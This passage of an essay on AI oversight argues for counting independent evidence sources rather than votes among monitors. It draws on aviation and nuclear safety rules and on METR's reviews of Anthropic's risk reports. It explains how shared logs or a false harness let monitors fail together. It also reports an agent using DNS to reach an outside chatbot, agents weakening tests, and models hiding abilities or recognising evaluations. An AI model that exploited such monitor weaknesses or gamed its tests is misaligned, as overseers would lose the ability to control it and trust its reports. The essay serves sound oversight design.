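| Five reviewers, three of whom share a data source | 3 | 1 |
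| The same five reviewers | 4 | 2 |
| Three different models that all read one log | 2 | 1 |
| Three copies of one model with separate evidence, counting only faults in the evidence | 2 | 2 |
| The same three copies, counting faults in the model as well | 2 | 1 |
| Three reviewers with nothing in common | 3 | 3 |

Adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can never improve the result, because the three who share a data source can still approve the action by themselves. If the overseer added five reviewers with nothing in common and required six approvals out of ten, a bad action would get through only if four faults occurred, the shared one and three others. The stricter rule would also block more good actions, so replacing the shared data source for two of the original reviewers may be the better option.

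A reviewer exposed to a fault may not be fooled by it, since one of the three might notice that the usage data is a week old. The count by He and Yu is therefore cautious. They prove that it never exceeds the number of faults needed to cause a real unsafe approval, provided the list of faults and dependencies is complete. The method also relies on records of what each reviewer read, so if a harness left a shared source out of its log, two reviewers would look separate. He and Yu have tested the method only in calculations and simulations, and have prepared 120 tasks for trials with actual models.

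Some evidence from AI models suggests that counting sources works better than counting votes. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that a rule requiring approval from monitors with at least two independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at equal safety.

### Shared causes that nobody has seen

Researchers can measure correlation only on mistakes they can recognise, so a panel's reviewers might show little correlation on every known kind of fault and still all miss an unfamiliar kind. He and Yu's own results support this objection. When an overseer discovers a new common cause, the number of faults needed to reach enough reviewers can fall but never rise, so any count of independent monitors is an upper limit. For example, two reviewers who use separate programs look independent until someone finds that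 both programs query the same database.

Even for known kinds of fault, it takes many tests to show that monitors fail independently. A few hundred planted faults are enough to show that one monitor misses about 10%. If three such monitors failed independently, all three would miss only 0.1% of faults, and confirming a rate that low takes thousands of cases. Multiplying the three individual rates avoids those tests, but it assumes the independence they are meant to establish. The BFU faced a similar problem after the incident near Bilbao, when it wanted to estimate how likely another such incident was. It had airline data on how often individual sensors gave constant readings, but an estimate based on those rates also requires an assumption about how often two sensors freeze together.

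However, an overseer can find common causes before anything fails by asking what the monitors all depend on. For the three sensors on the A320, the answer could have included the maintenance crew, the design and the weather, even if nobody knew that anything had ever frozen. For AI monitors, the equivalent questions are who wrote the log they read, which company trained them, who wrote their instructions and which machines they run on. This method will miss causes that nobody thinks of, but it doesn't require data on past errors.

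A common failure can also be detected without knowing its cause. The BEA blamed water from the rinse for the frozen sensors on flight 888T. After the 2014 incident, the manufacturer examined all three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage, so better rules for washing planes might not have helped the second flight. A check for sensors that stay constant while the plane's speed and altitude change could have caught both failures. The US Department of Transportation has published a rule requiring computers or software that better detect blocked sensors on this family of aircraft, including several blocked at once. An overseer of AI monitors can run a similar check by sending a planted fault to the whole panel at the same time. If every monitor misses it, the overseer knows that they have failed together, whatever the reason.

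An overseer can include an allowance for unknown common causes in the calculation. If each monitor misses 10% of faults and 1 miss in 100 has an unknown common cause, three monitors all miss about 0.2% of faults, instead of the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent. A fourth monitor lowers this to 0.11%, and a fifth to 0.10%. Claiming a lower rate would require evidence that fewer than 1 in 100 misses have a common cause, which a sixth monitor would not provide.

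## How much redundancy an oversight regime needs

After grouping monitors by what they depend on, an overseer has to decide how many separate sources to use. The number depends on whether the agent can stop when one source is false until somebody resolves the disagreement, or has to keep working.

### Stopping, isolating and carrying on

Suppose each reliable source gives the complete correct answer and up to $s$ sources can be false at once. If the agent can pause whenever the sources disagree, $s+1$ sources are enough, because that is the number needed to detect a false one. Identifying which sources are false takes $2s+1$, but the extra $s$ don't have to run all the time, because the overseer can consult them while the agent waits. If the agent has to keep working despite a disagreement, all $2s+1$ must be in place before the decision.

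| What must happen when a source is false | Sources needed if one can be false | Sources needed if up to $s$ can be false | When the overseer needs them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent stops | 2 | $s+1$ | Before each decision |
| The overseer identifies the false source | 3 | $2s+1$ | $s+1$ before the decision, the rest after a disagreement |
| The agent carries on correctly | 3 | $2s+1$ | Before each decision |

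These numbers are for a single overseer who receives every source directly. Several overseers who have to act together may need $3s+1$ parties.

An overseer needs fewer sources if faults come one at a time and it removes each false source before the next fault. Outvoting two simultaneous false sources takes five sources in total, but four are enough if the two faults come in turn. Removing the first false source leaves three, and if one of those becomes false, the other two can outvote it.

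A source that goes silent is also easier to handle than one that gives a false reading, since the overseer knows to ignore it. If sources fail only by going silent, $s+1$ of them are enough for oversight to continue. An overseer can turn some false readings into missing ones. For example, the server in the repair case could attach the run's number and a hash of the code to every exit code, and the overseer could discard any exit code whose number or hash doesn't match the current run.

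Stopping helps only if the agent can stop at a safe point. A plane can't stop in mid-air, which is one reason to fit three angle sensors instead of two. Most coding work can wait, since an unmerged repair does no harm overnight. An agent halfway through moving customer records between databases is more like the plane, so an overseer who wants to rely on stopping has to divide the job into reversible steps.

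An oversight regime also has to stop the agent in time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another 2.5 hours. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. Automatically pausing the agent during the review would have helped much more than adding a second monitor that raised the alarm five minutes sooner.

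If an agent stops at every disagreement between sources, anyone who can falsify one source can halt it. This is a nuisance for a coding agent, but it could be serious for an agent that defends a hospital's network, where the third source is probably worth adding.

### Six signals from three sources

Suppose that in the repair case the test fails, but the harness reports a pass to the model and records one in the log. Misled by the harness, the model repeats the false result in its chain-of-thought and final report. The judge model reads the log and also reports a pass. The outside server's exit code and the overseer's rerun show a failure, but the log, chain-of-thought, final report and judge all show a pass, so a majority vote accepts the broken repair by four to two.

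Three sources write the six signals: the harness, the server and the overseer. Before the overseer's rerun, only the harness and the server have reported, and their signals contradict each other. The overseer can pause the agent but can't tell which source is wrong. The rerun identifies the wrong source, provided that at most one is wrong. If the server and the rerun both show a failure, the harness is wrong. If only the rerun shows a failure, the overseer's machine is wrong.

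To compare the possible rules, suppose each source is independently wrong about the test in 1 run out of 100:

| Rule | Runs in which the overseer accepts a wrong result | Runs that stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of the six signals | 1% | None |
| Majority of the three sources | 0.03% | None |
| Stop unless the harness and the server agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Stop unless all three sources agree | 0.0001% | 3% |

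The six-signal vote is wrong exactly when the harness is, so including the server and the rerun doesn't make it more accurate. Two sources with a pause do better than three with a vote, as long as the overseer can tolerate pauses in 2% of runs.

The four signals count as one only when the harness is giving false information. If the harness is sound but the agent's report is false, the log is a separate source and can expose it. An overseer therefore has to recount the independent signals for each fault that seems possible. A record kept outside the harness, such as the model provider's copy of the messages, can also change the count.

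The number of separate sources also depends on what the overseer is trying to find out. The three sources are separate evidence of whether the test passed, but the agent can influence all three as evidence of whether the program works. This is because the server and the overseer may both be running a test that the agent has weakened. To prevent this, the overseer can run the original test from a copy made before the agent started.

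The conclusion about the false harness also assumes that neither the agent nor the harness can write to the server or the overseer's machine, that the server and the overseer test the same version of the code, and that they share nothing else that could make both wrong. The last assumption is needed because groups of signals may fail together, and the overseer can always recover the answer only if no two of these groups cover every signal between them. If the harness holds a password to the cloud account that runs both the server and the overseer's machine, the three sources may amount to a single source.

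### What more checks cost

Every extra check can raise false alarms. If each of $n$ independent checks raises one in a share $a$ of sound runs, the share of sound runs with at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

If 20 independent checks each raise a false alarm on 1% of tasks, about 18% of tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. A company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day would then have to review about 180 of them because of false alarms, which is 30 hours of work at ten minutes each. With a single check, it would have to review about 10. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 20 checks could raise a false alarm on only 0.05% of tasks.

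If the checks tend to raise false alarms on the same runs, the burden is smaller. At the extreme, all 20 go off together in 1% of runs. But checks this similar probably also miss the same faults, so the smaller burden comes from having less redundancy than 20 independent checks would provide.

The overseer could also investigate only when at least two checks go off, which reduces the share from 18% to 1.7%. This is a bad tradeoff when the checks monitor different things, because often only one of them can detect a particular fault.

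Another way to save work is to check in stages, with a quick filter first and a slower review of whatever it flags. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed only those. Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 at the second stage would have left people with 9,200 transcripts to read.

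Splitting a review into stages does not add redundancy, however, because a fault gets through if either stage misses it. Two stages that each catch 95% of faults catch about 90% together. Anthropic's smaller scan in July, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, failed at the first stage. The search that gathered the transcripts overlooked a set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

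Every monitor also needs upkeep. If an overseer has 20 monitors and each is broken 4% of the time, as in the earlier example with monthly tests, then more than half the time at least one of them is broken. This worry seems realistic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. An overseer with a limited budget may do better with three monitors and frequent tests than with ten that nobody checks.

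### Responses short of stopping

Because most alarms are false, fully stopping the agent at each one will disrupt a lot of work, and staff will be tempted to turn checks off. A graded response can be less disruptive. When sources disagree, the overseer can let the agent continue but hold back its work, remove its permission to use the network or delete files, or pause it and ask a person.

A simple calculation shows how to choose. Suppose that 2% of disagreements come from real trouble. Narrowing the agent's permissions costs $2 in lost work and prevents 90% of the harm, while pausing for a person costs $20 and prevents all of it. The best choice depends on how much harm the agent could do:

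| Possible harm | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of narrowing permissions | Expected cost of asking a person | Cheapest response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $1 | $2.10 | $20 | Continue |
| $500 | $10 | $3 | $20 | Narrow permissions |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $102 | $20 | Ask a person |

The figures are invented, and the 2% would be hard to estimate in practice, but a rough estimate is often good enough because the thresholds are far apart. With these costs, narrowing permissions is the best response whenever the possible harm is between about $110 and $9,000.

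Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend instructing an agent as carefully as a junior operator while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. They also count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the matter to a person. This is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason to train agents to guess. But an agent that referred every decision to a person would look perfectly reliable by this standard, so an overseer should also count the referrals.

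A person also adds a source only if they look at something new. A reviewer who reads the harness's log belongs to the same group as the judge model, and people are not especially good at spotting altered logs. In the repair case, asking the reviewer to rerun the test would be more useful.

### Rules from nuclear power and industrial safety

Nuclear regulators use the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still do its job after any one failure. Applying it doesn't require failure rates. US regulations for nuclear plants count multiple failures that result from a single occurrence as one failure, which is the same principle as counting sources by writer. A false harness therefore counts as one failure, even though it corrupts four signals. The repair case meets the criterion if the system's job is to stop a failing repair and the overseer compares the sources, because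 the exit code alone is enough to reveal the conflict.

The same regulations generally require a plant to keep its minimum redundancy when one channel is out of service, so a plant that needs three channels may install four. An overseer who takes monitors offline for testing or updates needs a similar spare. The regulations also require that the systems protecting the reactor still work after a failure in the systems that control it. For an AI agent, this is a reason not to run the monitor inside the harness.

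The weakness of the single-failure criterion is that it gives no credit for guarding against two unrelated failures, even when they are likely, as the operators at Three Mile Island discovered. To judge whether one failure is the right number to plan for, an overseer needs some idea of how often sources fail.

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, combines redundancy with failure rates. A system has a hardware fault tolerance of $N$ if it can still perform its safety function after any $N$ faults, but $N+1$ could prevent it. This depends on the voting rule as well as on the number of channels. The table applies the idea to monitors that can stop an agent, and assumes that each one independently misses 10% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound runs:

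| Arrangement | Hardware fault tolerance | Faults missed | Sound runs stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Two monitors, either can stop the agent | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Two monitors, both must agree to stop it | 0 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three monitors, any two can stop it | 1 | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The standard sets stricter requirements for complex components whose failures engineers don't fully understand, and an AI model would surely be one. If between 60% and 90% of such a component's failures are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics, then under one of the standard's two routes, a single component can meet only the lowest of four safety integrity levels. A fault tolerance of 1 allows the second level, and a fault tolerance of 2 allows the third. Below 60%, a single component can't meet any level.

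These rules cover random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, so they don't directly show how much redundancy AI monitors need. For mistakes in design and software, the standard relies mainly on requirements for how people develop and check the product. A judge model that overlooks a weakened test will probably overlook it again in the next similar log, so its misses are more like design mistakes than random failures. Two copies of the model would have a fault tolerance of 1 on paper but offer almost no protection against such a miss.

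AI oversight also lacks failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails because thousands of identical relays have run for a known number of hours. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents rarely include the number of tasks or tool calls during which an incident could have happened, so nobody can turn them into rates. They add that evidence about a system goes out of date when its model, tools or reference documents change.

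At the highest level of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, a safety function that acts only when needed must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. (Rabanser and colleagues give a limit of 1 in 100,000, which is the bottom of the standard's range for that level.) To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this target, it would have to catch about 30,000 independent planted faults without a miss, and then a new set after each change of model. US aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show this, because it would take about 340,000 years of flight without such an error. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and follow strict design rules.

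Better models alone may not close this gap. Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. For now, an overseer can use the parts of these standards that don't depend on rates, by assuming the worst single occurrence, keeping protection separate from control, and testing every channel regularly.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

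An AI developer that argues its models are safe also has to count its sources. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives eight claims to support its conclusion that the risk from misalignment is low. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others are about the models' aims, including the claim that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The report also makes several claims that safeguards, such as monitoring of internal use, would probably prevent catastrophic harm if a model were misaligned.

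Four kinds of evidence support the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how the company trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Suppose each favours safety by 3 to 1. If they are independent, together they favour it by 81 to 1. But the experience with earlier models presumably comes partly from tests like those in the alignment assessment, and models that recognise tests would weaken both kinds of evidence. If those two count as one, the ratio falls to 27 to 1. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

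The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This review might find errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent evidence of whether Claude models are misaligned.

METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that the public version left out led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

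They also lacked confidence that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. This may be the most serious criticism, because if the methods would produce a "low" rating even when the risk was higher, that rating is not evidence that the risk is low.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Like a judge model that reads only the harness's log, a reviewer in this position can find a weak argument but would have difficulty finding false evidence.

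Limited capability is a useful ground for safety because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whether or not it is misaligned. METR also runs its own capability evaluations of public models, so this evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic. The evidence about capability and the evidence about alignment could still fail together if a model hid its abilities as well as its goals, which makes the claim about covert abilities especially important.

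METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusions partly on outside evidence. Its agreement in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on experience with earlier models and on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but suspected that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment assessment. Its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) accepted that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, though it judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied partly on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

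A lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because incidents can go unnoticed until somebody searches for them. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but nobody had found it when METR wrote its review in March. It happened in a cybersecurity evaluation, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use.

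The field also has no agreed way to measure this risk. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about it are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence of their own and to publish as much of it as possible. That would add an independent source of evidence, which another review of the company's report would not do.

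METR has since done one review with much wider access, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The argument from limited capability is therefore unlikely to last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so they can no longer show how much further a model has advanced. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable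 are weakening. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a developer will have to rely on safeguards and on evidence about the model's aims. In October, neither was METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low.
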